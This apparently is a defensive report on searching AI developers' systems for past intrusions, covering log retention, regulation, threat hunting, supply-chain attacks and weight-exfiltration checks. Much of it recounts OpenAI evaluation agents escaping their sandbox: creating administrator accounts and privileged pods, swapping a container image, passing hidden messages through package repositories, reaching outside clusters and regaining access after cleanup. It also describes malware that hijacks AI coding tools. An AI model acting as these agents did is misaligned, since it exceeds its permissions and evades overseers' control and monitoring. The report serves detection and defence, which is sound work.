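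For the rest of the environment, Bank Negara's policy offers a usable method. It defines a critical system by the damage its failure would do to a bank's services, and requires banks to map how such systems connect to each other and to outside parties. An AI developer could define a critical system as one that lets someone read, change or run an unreleased model, or create credentials for a system that does. This definition would include OpenAI's package server, which held no weights but could reach the internet on behalf of machines that were supposed to be isolated.

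The assessment would also cover equipment that researchers seldom think about. Mandiant reports that spies capture traffic on routers and remote-access devices and collect passwords as they pass through, without touching a server. Ransomware groups target backups and hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer. Whoever controls a hypervisor can bypass security software inside the machines it hosts. It would be a serious mistake to leave these systems out of scope because they contain no research data.

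Staff laptops with AI coding tools also deserve attention because malware has begun to use those tools. Mandiant describes credential-stealing malware called QUIETVAULT that checks an infected machine for AI command-line tools and prompts them to search for configuration files. The AI tool's history may then hold part of the evidence. Assessors who collect only system logs could see a trusted program opening files but miss the instructions that made it do so.

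Besides employees' accounts, the list has to include shared research credentials, service accounts, credentials given to agents, vendors' accounts and those of former staff. It also has to include long-lived tokens and session cookies, which keep a user logged in. Mandiant found that intruders steal these to get past multi-factor authentication, so the login records may show nothing wrong. Bank Negara requires each online credential to belong to a single user. Where a developer has allowed many jobs to share a credential, the scope should also cover scheduler and network records that might distinguish the jobs.

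Vendors are harder to assess because the developer doesn't control the evidence. PwC's *Revised BNM Risk Management in Technology Policy Document* (2025), a summary for Malaysian banks, advises them to renegotiate supplier contracts so that suppliers must disclose incidents immediately and give a timetable for repairs. An AI developer without such a clause depends on the vendor's goodwill. The scope should list each vendor, the access it had, the logs it has agreed to supply and the months they cover. If a vendor refuses to supply logs, the assessors should record its systems as unsearched.

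The developer should write down what it leaves out of the assessment, why, and who decided. Otherwise a later reader may mistake a search of three clusters for a search of the whole company.

### How far back to look

A short look-back period could miss long intrusions. The median dwell time was 14 days overall but 122 days for espionage in Mandiant's data, which come from a year in which it spent over 500,000 hours on investigations. In the same data, dwell times for BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network devices, reached nearly 400 days.

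The median length of a set of intrusions doesn't show how long the longest ones lasted. Suppose that ten intrusions lasted 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 15, 30, 122, 200 and 400 days. Their mean is about 80 days and their median is 14, and the median would still be 14 if the longest had lasted 4,000 days. Ninety days of logs would reach the beginning of seven of the ten, and the other three would probably be the ones that mattered most to an AI developer.

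The espionage median has the same problem, because a developer that searched back 122 days would miss the start of about half of the intrusions behind that figure. The victims were also a mixed group, and few of them will have had anything like a research cluster. The rise Mandiant reports in the overall median is a reminder that such figures also depend on which cases investigators saw that year.

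Many companies keep logs for 90 days. On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, such logs would have gone back only to 21 April. The first unexpected file on the package server dates from 20 April, one day before those logs would begin.

In that case the loss would have been small. The logs would still have covered the agents' first requests to one another on 12 and 13 May and their first internet access on 26 May. But logs kept for 90 days lose their oldest day every day, so starting promptly can matter as much as keeping logs for longer. An assessor who began on 12 August would have had nothing from before 14 May, and one who began on 25 August would have missed the first internet access too. If the search had begun with the alert of 27 June, the logs would have reached back to 29 March, three weeks before the first file.

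Other evidence may survive after the logs are gone. Files usually have their own dates, for example, and OpenAI preserved the package server's storage when it took the machine offline on 5 July. File dates are weaker evidence than a separate log because an intruder with administrator rights can change them.

Mandiant recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending those from network devices and hypervisors to central storage. To trace a 400-day intrusion back to its start, a developer needs about 13 months of logs, plus enough to cover the time it takes to notice the problem and stop old logs from being deleted. Keeping logs for 18 months would allow nearly five months for that. RAND warns that the most advanced campaigns usually run for years, which is a reason to keep logs even longer.

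The usual objection to keeping records for a long time is cost. That is a fair objection for full recordings of network traffic on a research cluster, but a much weaker one for summaries of outgoing connections and records of logins, new credentials and permission changes. These take up far less space, and assessors can use them to answer many of their first questions. A developer could keep them for three years and the full traffic recordings for three months. Assessors would then know who had access in a given month, even if they could no longer see everything that was done with it.

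The look-back period should depend on the reason for the search, and it can differ between systems. After a supplier's breach, it should start when the intruder entered the supplier's systems, which may be long before the public announcement. In a scheduled assessment, it should overlap with the period the previous search covered. Otherwise, anything the last assessors missed would fall outside every later look-back period.

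### What to preserve before the search

A search changes the systems being searched. Assessors log in, run tools and open files, and staff who hear about a possible intrusion start changing passwords and rebuilding machines. Automatic deletion also continues, so the first job is to suspend it for every log in scope, including logs held by cloud providers and vendors. This takes minutes if somebody has already worked out how to do it and who may order it.

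Investigators next collect the evidence that disappears fastest. The memory of a running machine holds programs, connections and keys that may exist nowhere else, and a restart erases it. Containers on a research cluster vanish when their jobs end, so the scheduler has to hold suspicious ones while someone copies them. After memory, investigators copy disks and then the central logs. Mandiant points out that network devices have little storage and can't run ordinary security tools, so investigators may find few traces on them. BRICKSTORM runs in memory on such devices but routinely survives restarts and standard repairs, so restarting a device may erase evidence without removing the intruder.

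Assessing a developer's own agents requires evidence that an ordinary responder wouldn't think to save: the transcripts, the instructions each agent received, the sandbox settings, the list of permitted connections and the exact version of the model. Assessors need the settings to tell whether a connection broke the rules, and the model to rerun the test and see whether the behaviour returns. A model that has learned to escape is also dangerous to keep in ordinary storage, so it belongs in a locked archive with no route to a computing cluster.

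The copies must go somewhere the intruder can't reach. Ransomware groups now delete backups from cloud storage, and Mandiant recommends keeping backups in storage that nobody can alter and that is separate from the company's main login system. The same precautions suit evidence. For each copy, staff should record who made it, when, from which machine, and its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They should also note each system's clock setting, because an error of a few minutes can reverse the apparent order of two events.

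Staff need to discuss the assessment on a channel the intruder can't read. Bank Negara requires banks to maintain a separate communication channel for use when an attacker has compromised the main one. At an AI developer, agents may also be able to read internal chat and documents. If the suspected intruder is an agent, the assessors should keep their plan off any system that agents can access.

Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the damage. When an intruder is taking weights, responders should cut the connection even if that means losing the data in a machine's memory. In less urgent cases, they can often isolate a machine from the network without turning it off, which protects both the company and the evidence.

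### What the rules for AI developers require

Four sets of rules and commitments apply most directly to the largest developers. The reporting deadlines below come from the EU code as published in July 2025 and the two state laws as signed later that year.

| Rule | Status | Search for past compromise | Outside security review | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Not required | Listed among the ways to test security | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
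| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Not required | Not required, but developers must publish how they use outside assessors | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect in January 2027 | Not required | Not required | 72 hours |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments of September 2026 | None reported | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | None reported |

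The EU code comes closest to dealing with intruders. Its signatories set a security goal that covers outside attackers and insiders, and its list of measures includes intrusion detection and outside reviews. These measures help a developer catch an intruder or test its defences, but it can carry out all of them without searching past records. METR notes that the code also requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. A developer could use the same tiers to decide when to search its records.

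SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how it secures unreleased weights. The state can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer must report unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some escapes by agents might meet that definition, but many would be debatable.

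The RAISE Act follows California's general approach of requiring a published framework and incident reports, but its reporting deadline is shorter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

Suppose an assessment finds on 1 March that somebody copied unreleased weights the previous autumn, and that nobody has come to harm. A signatory to the EU code would have until 6 March to send its first report under the code, but would have nothing to report under California's category for access to weights, which requires an injury.

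Under each of these rules, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, not when it occurs. This gives companies a reason not to search, since a thorough search may lead to a deadline, a regulator's inquiry and bad publicity, and a company that never searches may never have anything to report. Regulators could correct this by requiring developers to search, or by treating a developer more leniently when it finds and reports an old compromise through its own assessment.

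The White House Accord adds outside auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. Each company agrees terms with its auditors that determine what they may see and publish. Unless those terms also call for a search of the records, an auditor could approve the controls of a company that has an intruder in its systems.

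### A regulator that does require the search

Bank Negara Malaysia's policy *Risk Management in Technology*, revised on 28 November 2025, requires banks and other financial institutions to commission an "independent compromise assessment" of the infrastructure behind their critical systems at least once every three years. *Meeting Bank Negara Malaysia's RMiT Requirements with Picus* (Özeren Hacıoğlu, 2026), a guide from a security vendor, quotes the current wording.

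The policy treats the search for past compromise as a separate duty from the tests that AI rules tend to emphasise. Banks must also monitor their systems continuously, scan for vulnerabilities every quarter, commission penetration tests every year and stage a realistic attack on themselves every three years. The search is easy to overlook among so many requirements, and PwC's summary of the testing schedule leaves it out.

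The wording Özeren Hacıoğlu quotes sets no look-back period, but another clause requires banks to keep logs of users' activity in critical systems for at least three years, which is also the maximum gap between assessments. A bank that follows both rules should therefore have records reaching back to its previous assessment. An AI developer that ordered an assessment every three years but kept 90 days of logs would have usable records for about a twelfth of that period.

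Bank Negara can also enforce its policy. If it finds serious weaknesses, it may order an independent outside review, a repair plan or additional capital. Scoop.my's *Bank Rakyat fined RM1mil over cybersecurity and customer data lapses* (2026) reports that Bank Rakyat was fined one million ringgit in January for failing to meet the policy's cybersecurity standards and to protect customer information. The article doesn't link the fine to a missed compromise assessment. Still, a bank has more reason to follow the policy than a company has to keep a voluntary promise.

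The central bank applies the rules by size as well as by type of business. The November revision extended them to some payment and remittance companies that handle at least 5% of their market in Malaysia, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bank Negara Malaysia revises policy document on Risk Management in Technology* (2026) explains. Legislators similarly apply some AI duties only to large developers, so they could add a duty to search for breaches without placing it on every start-up.

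The three-year interval would be too long for AI developers. OpenAI's agents reached another company's clusters less than seven weeks after first getting internet access, and a developer may train several generations of models in three years. A version for AI might require an independent assessment every year and before any move to a higher risk tier. It might also require developers to keep the main access logs for at least twice the interval between assessments, so that each search could re-examine part of the period the last one covered.

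### Security levels and developers' own policies

RAND proposes five security levels for companies that hold valuable model weights, ranging from defences that should stop amateurs to defences that should stop the most capable states in their highest-priority operations. A developer can use these levels to identify the attackers it expects and choose a look-back period to match. A company worried mainly about criminals might accept a few months of logs, but one that wants to withstand states has to plan for intruders who stay for years.

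A security level describes how well a company should resist an attack, so meeting one doesn't show whether an earlier attack succeeded. If an intruder is already inside when a developer moves from the second level to the third, the intruder could keep their access and any credentials they have created. Assessing the environment before the change and replacing old credentials during it would reduce that risk.

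The developers' own policies have the same gap. METR compared twelve of them as they stood in December 2025. All but Naver's covered the security of model weights, and all twelve included some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or outside party. METR identifies nine elements that the policies have in common, and a search for past compromise is not among them. Companies may still carry out such searches, but outsiders can't hold a company to doing so if its policy doesn't mention them.

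A developer could close the gap with a short addition to its policy that specifies which events trigger an assessment, the longest permitted interval between assessments, the minimum period for keeping logs, and who decides the scope. This addition could be legally binding under SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

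## Searching accounts, servers and build systems for signs of an intruder

Once a developer has set the scope and preserved the records, the assessors search in eight steps:

1. List the systems and accounts in scope.
2. Collect evidence from each of them.
3. Compare each system with a known-good baseline.
4. Sweep for known indicators of compromise.
5. Search for the behaviour of an attacker.
6. Investigate each hit.
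7. Work out how far a confirmed compromise reaches.
8. Remove the intruder.

Assessors usually repeat some of these steps, because each confirmed finding gives them new accounts, addresses and dates to search for.

### Inventory and collection

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) makes an equipment inventory step zero of Mandiant's checklist for finding BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network devices. The security team first lists equipment that every organisation has, such as firewalls and virtualisation platforms. It then asks other departments about specialised equipment it may not know about. Finally, it scans the network for live addresses from which no security software is reporting. The scan can find machines that somebody meant to retire or that a supplier installed for a sales trial. At an AI developer, it will probably also find forgotten research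 machines.

The account inventory should list each account's owner, purpose and approval. An administrator account with no owner is worth investigating even before anyone checks the logs.

Assessors then check that each source of evidence exists and records what its owners think it records. *TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019) includes this check in a search method written for US Cyber Command at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. The check could expose missing logs in MLflow, a program for tracking experiments and storing models. MLflow needs extra settings at start-up to properly log the requests a model thief would make, according to Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, an IBM guide to attacks on training systems. A developer that discovers this during an assessment can turn the logging on but can't recover the logs missing from earlier months.

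Daszczyszak and colleagues warn that most evidence of an intruder, such as a program that runs for a minute, is short-lived and that nobody can collect it afterwards. An assessment therefore depends heavily on what routine monitoring has already recorded. Sensors at the edge of the network may capture the break-in and the exfiltration, but they reveal little of what happens in between, when the intruder moves from machine to machine and gains more rights. Assessors need records from the machines themselves to see those steps.

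A company that stores many copies of model weights can also store such records from its workstations, though security teams often object that they are too bulky to keep. The MITRE researchers cite an experiment in which 100 to 200 megabytes of audit data per Windows workstation per day were enough to detect 85% of the malware that ran. At 200 megabytes each, 5,000 workstations would produce a terabyte a day. A cluster machine that runs thousands of short jobs may produce much more data than a workstation, and assessors may have to settle for records of its logins, program starts and outgoing connections.

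If time is short, investigators should first collect evidence from the systems an attacker most wants to reach, those an attacker has to pass through, and those defenders rely on to detect intruders. At an AI developer, these would include the storage that holds model weights, the login system, the package mirror and the central log store.

### Comparison with a known-good baseline

A known-good baseline is a record of how a system should look, including its approved accounts, installed programs, start-up scripts and permitted connections. Assessors compare the system with this record and look for an explanation of every difference. They don't need to know anything about the attacker, so the method can reveal an intruder whose tools nobody has seen before.

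The baseline must predate the intrusion or come from somewhere the intruder could not edit. If OpenAI had taken a snapshot of its package server on 1 July 2026 as a baseline, the two administrator accounts that agents had created five days earlier would have counted as normal. Better baselines include the configuration files engineers use to build a server, HR's list of current staff, and approved change requests.

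The publisher's source repository is the natural baseline for checking a software package. In May 2026, an attacker uploaded a poisoned version, 2.4.6, of a Python library belonging to the French AI company Mistral. The latest genuine version was 2.4.5. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) records that the repository had no version tag, commit or release process run matching 2.4.6. Anyone who compared the package with the repository would have seen that the project's own pipeline had not produced it.

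The same check would not have caught the poisoned packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries attacked in the same campaign. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*, the malicious packages came out of TanStack's own release pipeline, because the attackers' code had taken over the build machine partway through a build. The packages' origin was therefore genuine, even though their contents were malicious. To catch this, assessors would have to compare each package's files with the source code, or rebuild the package on a clean machine and compare the results.

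OpenAI's agents tried something similar inside the company. From 9 July they made the package server store their own container image (the packaged set of files from which a container starts) under the name of a trusted one. Assessors could have detected the substitution by comparing the image's cryptographic hash with the publisher's, but not by checking the name alone. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had run the substitute.

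A baseline comparison can also miss anything the intruder has already removed. Yoder and colleagues describe spies who created a local account, used it to install BRICKSTORM and then deleted it. The same group copied virtual machines that held passwords, and one copy in the log Mandiant published existed for less than half an hour. In several cases the spies had also removed the backdoor itself, and investigators found it only in old backups. Assessors therefore need each system's change history as well as its present state, and they should also scan the backups.

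Jobs on a research cluster vary too much for a baseline, and Daszczyszak and colleagues consider defining normal behaviour "often a futile exercise" even on ordinary corporate networks. A developer will get more from baselines of things that should rarely change, such as administrator accounts, signing keys, network routes and start-up scripts. The developer can leave the jobs to the later steps.

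### Known indicators and attacker behaviour

In a sweep, assessors search every machine and log for traces that investigators elsewhere have linked to attacks. Most of these traces are file hashes, internet addresses and domain names. Software can search for them automatically, so even a small company can afford a sweep.

The weakness of such indicators is that attackers can change them. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes are at the bottom, because even a trivial edit to a file gives it a new hash. Internet addresses and domain names take slightly more work to change, since the attacker may need a new hosting provider or registration. Traces such as the intervals at which malware contacts its server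 rank higher, followed by the attacker's tools and, at the top, the attacker's methods.

Ranking by precision reverses the order. A matching hash identifies a particular file almost with certainty. A method such as reading many passwords in a short time is less conclusive, because either an intruder or a legitimate program that replaces old passwords might do it.

In January 2023, AlienVault, an open database of threats, listed about 5.5 million file hashes but only 631 attacker groups and about 27,000 malware families, or roughly 200 hashes per family. Searching for a family's behavior is therefore a much smaller task than keeping up with its hashes, provided that somebody has worked out what that behavior is.

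Attackers can't easily change their methods because the victim's technology limits their options. Daszczyszak and colleagues argue that a given operating system offers relatively few ways to carry out a task, and that even very capable attackers must use them or put substantial resources into inventing new ones. Someone who wants data from a cluster still has to run a program there, get permission to read the data and move it out.

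Assessors who search only for known indicators can miss BRICKSTORM. In the samples that Mandiant recovered, the attackers never used the same control domain for two victims, so searching one victim's logs for another's domains would have found nothing. Yoder and colleagues conclude that finding this group requires searching for its methods.

Sweeps are still worth doing, because attackers don't always change the indicators that they could. Paine and colleagues give the example of APT33, a group that the security industry considers state-sponsored. British investigators and their industry partners compiled a list of nine hashes and email subject lines, five addresses and seven domain names, and shared it with other organisations so that they could search their own networks. Assessors can also search old logs for new indicators, and may find an attack that nobody could have recognised at the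 time. This works only if the logs still exist and the intruder hasn't altered them.

A search for behaviour begins with a hypothesis, for example that someone has used a research notebook, an interactive document for writing and running code, to gain control of the cloud machine it runs on. Hawkins describes such an attack on Amazon's SageMaker service, in which the attacker attaches a malicious script that runs when the notebook starts. To test the hypothesis, the assessors look for a single account that, from one network address and within 24 hours, lists the notebooks, creates a start-up script, stops a notebook, changes its settings and starts it again.

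Each of these events is ordinary on its own, and the attacker can easily change the script and the address. The sequence is harder to avoid because the service requires most of the steps. But the searcher chose the 24-hour window, and an attacker who waits two days between steps would escape this query. Assessors should therefore run it again with a longer window and accept more false hits.

Known indicators are less useful against a developer's own agents, because an agent can write a new script in every run and no database will contain its hash. Assessors looking for agents will have to rely mainly on behaviour and baselines.

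### Where to look, and what else leaves the same trace

The table covers the main sources of evidence in an AI development environment. In most cases the innocent explanation will be the right one.

| Evidence source | What to look for | Most common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity logs: logins, new accounts, changes to permissions | An administrator account that nobody approved; one session in use from two distant places | An engineer created the account during an outage and skipped the paperwork; an employee turned on a VPN |
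| Cloud control logs: changes to rented machines, networks and storage | A new opening to the internet; a new access key; an account that suddenly lists everything it can reach | A deployment tool, or an engineer testing a new one |
| Cluster scheduler | A job with access to the files of the machine underneath it; a job with no owner or matching experiment | Monitoring or storage software that needs this access to work |
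| Package mirror | Files that are not packages; repositories that nobody requested; requests to unfamiliar outside addresses | A researcher using the server to share files |
| Build pipeline | A component published only hours before the build; a release with no matching commit | An automatic update, or an urgent fix that someone released by hand |
| Notebooks | A new start-up script followed by a restart; use of a notebook's stored password from another machine | A researcher installing libraries, or moving work to a bigger machine |
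| Secrets store | One account reading many secrets for the first time | A scheduled replacement of passwords, or a move to a new system |
| Coding-agent logs | An agent opening folders of credentials or contacting an unfamiliar server; instructions that the user did not write | The agent looking for settings while it fixes a fault that the user reported |
| Network devices and hypervisors | Traffic from a device's management address to the internet; a copied virtual machine that soon disappears | The manufacturer's updates and crash reports; a backup or a test |

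Coding agents are the newest of these sources and one of the hardest to interpret. *Threats to AI infrastructure*, a guide from the security company Red Canary, recommends watching for agents that start other programs in rapid succession, especially when those programs open folders that hold cloud or login credentials. It also warns that agents' behavior varies so much that fixed rules will raise false alarms.

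The user's instructions often explain an agent's odd action. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, two command-line coding tools, keep prompt histories in files on the user's machine, and assessors can match those prompts to the programs the agent started. An intruder who controls the machine could edit these files, so Red Canary suggests sending requests to AI models through a central server that keeps its own log. Agents in training and evaluation runs leave fuller records, which assessors need to search separately.

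Hypervisor logs are easy to overlook, but they may be the only evidence of a serious theft. The spies behind BRICKSTORM copied virtual machines that held login systems and secrets stores, then read the files from the copies without switching them on. The security software on the copies never ran, so it recorded nothing. If an AI developer keeps its secrets store on a virtual machine, the assessors should ask for a record of every copy made of it, including copies since deleted.

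### Investigating each hit

For each hit, assessors identify the account, machine and program that produced it, and check what the account did just before and after. They then ask the account's owner for an explanation and check it against a separate record, such as a change request or an experiment log. They should ask by phone or in person, because an intruder with a stolen account could answer a chat message.

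A single weak trace rarely justifies much alarm. Suppose one job in 10,000 belongs to an intruder, and intruders' jobs are 20 times as likely as others to read an unfamiliar secret. A job that reads one still has only about a 0.2% chance of being an intruder's. If it also gains access to the host machine it runs on and contacts a new outside address, and each of these is again 20 times as likely for an intruder, the chance rises to about 44%. Red Canary recommends combining weak signals for this reason.

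The calculation assumes that harmless jobs produce the three traces independently. A deployment tool may produce all of them every day, so the real chance could be much lower than 44%. If assessors exclude such tools from the search, they will miss an intruder who steals a tool's account. They would do better to check that each run of the tool matches a change that somebody requested.

Daszczyszak and colleagues advise searchers to work with the people who run each system to learn which harmless activity will trigger a rule. At an AI developer, this means talking to the researchers who own the jobs, because only they are likely to know that an experiment needed 40 new repositories or that a test was supposed to have no internet access.

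Some hits will remain unexplained because the owner has left or the logs are incomplete. The assessors should list these separately, because calling them harmless would hide a gap in the findings, while treating them as intrusions would start an expensive response based on little evidence.

### The traces that OpenAI removed on 20 July

In the first hours of 20 July 2026, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six pods that models had created, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. (A pod is the basic unit of work in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines.) Another developer could search its own systems for accounts, pods and repositories like these.

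The account names would be useful mainly to OpenAI, whose responders could search for them to see what each account had done. One of the two accounts that agents created on 26 June was called karchive7dee-admin, a name no other company is likely to find in its logs. Other developers can instead search for administrator accounts created by anything other than an authorised person or an approved tool.

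OpenAI gives creation times for only three administrator accounts made by agents, two on 26 June and one on 19 July. Assessors would want to know when every such account was created and which account created it. Administrator access must have begun by the time the first one was created. If the creator of any account was unknown, there would probably be another compromised account still to find.

Assessors would check the pods for signs of access to the machines they run on. On 19 July an agent created a privileged pod that tried and failed to open a copy of a machine's disk, and a second pod succeeded shortly afterwards. Storage and monitoring software can need similar access, so assessors would compare each privileged pod with the list of approved software. They would also need the cluster's log of past changes, because a list of pods running on 20 July would not have included those deleted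 the day before. OpenAI's timeline records the deletion of agent-created pods and storage volumes at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began to stop the test runs.

The 311 repositories are the hardest of these traces to recognise, because creating a repository is a normal use of a package server. Assessors could look for repositories that contain no installable software and folders whose names read like sentences. Disabling the repositories cut off the agents' communication and, unlike deletion, should have kept the messages as evidence. Responders learned what to search for next from the messages, in which agents had shared credentials and techniques.

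Scoping means following such leads until they run out. One of the agents' files, stored publicly on another company's service, led OpenAI's security team to the outside account that agents were using for storage. That account held the credentials that linked the incident to Hugging Face's breach, and Hugging Face had also found the account in its own investigation.

The search must also cover any access that the intruder opened to others. On 19 July, agents created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among machines, in OpenAI's public cloud. The load balancers potentially exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. Assessors would have to search the traffic through them for outsiders as well as for agents. Assessors can reasonably stop when a full round of searching, using everything learned so far, finds no new account, machine or credential.

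### Removing the intruder

Acting on each finding as soon as it appears is a common mistake, according to CISA (2020), which summarises joint guidance from security agencies in five countries. If responders repair one machine too early, the intruder may notice and change methods. If they block the intruder's servers, they may lose sight of what the intruder is doing. Resetting passwords early may also fail, because the intruder probably has several credentials.

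The BRICKSTORM intrusions give this advice some support. In one case the spies installed a new copy of the backdoor after the victim had begun its response, evidently because they were watching the responders. They set it to stay silent until a date months away, so a month without activity would not have shown that they were gone.

Waiting is harder to justify when the intruder is the developer's own agent. The agent works fast, and the developer can stop it by ending its run, an option the victim of a spy abroad doesn't have. Stopping only that run would be a mistake if other runs can read the messages it left behind. OpenAI blocked the whole evaluation from running and then continued to investigate.

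Whoever the intruder is, the final removal should close every known route at once, including accounts, keys, scheduled tasks, altered images and network openings. After 20 July, OpenAI went much further than it had when it repaired the package server two weeks earlier. It reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, began fully rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage, and cut off outgoing connections from the environment. It later removed the package server from that environment.

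On 19 July, agents regained administrator access using key material left over from earlier activity. Responders should therefore replace every key the intruder could have read, and confirm that the old ones no longer work, before declaring the intruder gone. They should then repeat the search using the indicators they have gathered, and keep monitoring for at least as long as a delayed backdoor could plausibly stay dormant.

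### Poisoned packages at OpenAI and Mistral

AI companies use the same public software libraries as everyone else, and in spring 2026 attackers twice got into OpenAI through them. The first case involved Axios, a JavaScript library. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026) reports that attackers took over a maintainer's account and published two versions that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

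OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated process downloaded and ran one of the two compromised Axios versions on 31 March. The process was used to sign OpenAI's Mac applications and had access to the certificate that shows users an application is genuine. A thief with that certificate could have made malware look like ChatGPT.

OpenAI hired an outside forensic firm, examined the order and timing of the steps in the signing job, and concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate. It also reviewed every notarisation (Apple's check on Mac software before distribution) made with the certificate and checked its published applications for unauthorised changes. It found nothing unexpected in either.

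The review of notarisations was a good choice because Apple runs that service, and an intruder in OpenAI's build system would have struggled to hide a request to it. But the review could not rule out that someone had signed a malicious program without sending it to Apple. Macs block such programs by default, unless users override the block. OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway and replaced it. That seems right, because users only had to install an update, and they could have lost their data if OpenAI had wrongly assumed the certificate was safe.

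OpenAI traced the cause to two settings. The signing process fetched one of its components by a label that could move to a newer version, rather than by an exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. A waiting period of a few days gives others time to discover that a package is malicious.

The second case was the TanStack campaign of 11 May. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attackers released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and that the wider campaign hit more than 170 packages that day. The public warning came from outside the affected AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages may have exposed GitHub* (2026) reports that the security firm Aikido identified the TanStack attack, which began at around 19:20 UTC, and found poisoned Mistral packages hours later.

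OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, describes malware that reached two employees' devices and, from there, some of the code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI again hired a forensic firm, searched for misuse of the stolen credentials and for further access by the attacker, reviewed past notarisations, and checked its published software. It concluded that the attacker had taken "only limited credential material" from the repositories, and found no evidence of access to user data, production systems or intellectual property.

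The affected repositories also held signing certificates for several of OpenAI's products, so the company had to replace certificates for the second time in two months. After the Axios incident, it had begun introducing a minimum age for packages and other protections, but had not yet applied them to the two devices. An up-to-date inventory of which machines had the new settings would have shown where the risk remained.

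Mistral was both a victim of the campaign and a route to others. According to Mistral (2026), an automated worm led to the publication of poisoned versions of its libraries, each available for about three hours. The company traced its involvement to one developer's device, found no impact on its infrastructure, and closed the investigation on 14 May. The advisory does not describe how the company searched, so outsiders have less evidence for judging its conclusion than in OpenAI's case.

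Mistral did, however, give its users clear instructions for checking their systems. Users first check whether they installed an affected version. They also look in the files that list a project's exact dependencies, and in caches, private mirrors and container images, where a copy can remain long after the public package is removed. On Linux machines, they then search for a particular file in the temporary folder, the process running it, a setting the malware uses and an outgoing connection to one address.

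The malicious file was called transformers.pyz, which resembles the name of a popular AI library and would not stand out on a research machine. Checking its hash or location would identify it more reliably than checking its name. On a cluster, the file might disappear with the container that ran it, leaving only the connection log and the container image. Mistral therefore advises anyone who finds an affected version to clean the system, replace every secret accessible from it, and check the cloud logs for suspicious activity, as well as searching for the file.

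A match in the sweep also doesn't mean the attack worked. Mistral's poisoned JavaScript packages referred to a file that didn't exist, so their malicious code could not run, but the poisoned Python package worked and collected credentials. An assessor who treated both kinds of match the same way would either overstate the damage or miss the theft.

OpenAI's TanStack investigation traced one piece of malware from two laptops in its corporate environment. On 13 May, the day OpenAI published its findings, agents in its research environment were discovering the first notes that other agents had left on the package server. Searching for hashes or addresses from the TanStack attack would not have led investigators to that server.

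## Checking whether weights, data or code were copied or changed

Once assessors have confirmed unauthorised access, they need to find out whether the intruder copied or changed anything. Copying a file does not alter it, so assessors depend on records of who read it and what left the network. To detect changes, they need a trustworthy earlier version to compare the file with.

Assessors can rarely give a plain yes or no answer about whether something was stolen. NEAR AI, which runs AI models for customers, sorted its data into three groups after a break-in, as described in its *Security Incident Report* (2026). The first group was data the intruder had downloaded, which included account details for about 100 users and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. The second was data the intruder could have watched, namely the requests that one server was processing on 8 November.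 The third was stored conversations and uploaded files, where the company found no indication of access. An AI developer could sort its model versions, datasets and code repositories in the same way, and record which logs the assessors had searched for each item that showed no indication of access.

### Who read the weights

Developers keep weights in shared storage that can log every read, including the account, machine, file and number of bytes. Assessors can add up the bytes each account read during the look-back period and compare the total with the size of the model. Large models are normally split across many files, so a thief could read one file a day for weeks without making a large request. The total would still show that the account had read the whole model.

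Legitimate jobs also read all of a model's weights, so assessors have to match each full read to an approved job. RAND suggests copy-resistant interfaces, which let staff use a model without receiving its weights. Where a developer has introduced these interfaces, full reads from employees' own accounts should be rare enough to investigate each one.

Some thefts don't appear in storage logs. A server that is running a model already has the weights in memory, so an intruder who controls it doesn't need to read them from storage. Backups may also be kept in a separate system with its own logs, or none. Even when the logs show a full read of the weights, that shows only that somebody could have made a copy. To find out whether a copy left the network, assessors need records of outgoing traffic.

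### How long a copy takes to leave

Most networks can keep flow records, which list each connection's source, destination, time and number of bytes. These records show how much data a thief sent even if it was encrypted. A frontier model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending a copy at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

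| Outgoing rate | Time to send 2 terabytes | Amount sent per day | Time if the thief first compresses the weights 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2 terabytes, in one burst | 17 minutes |
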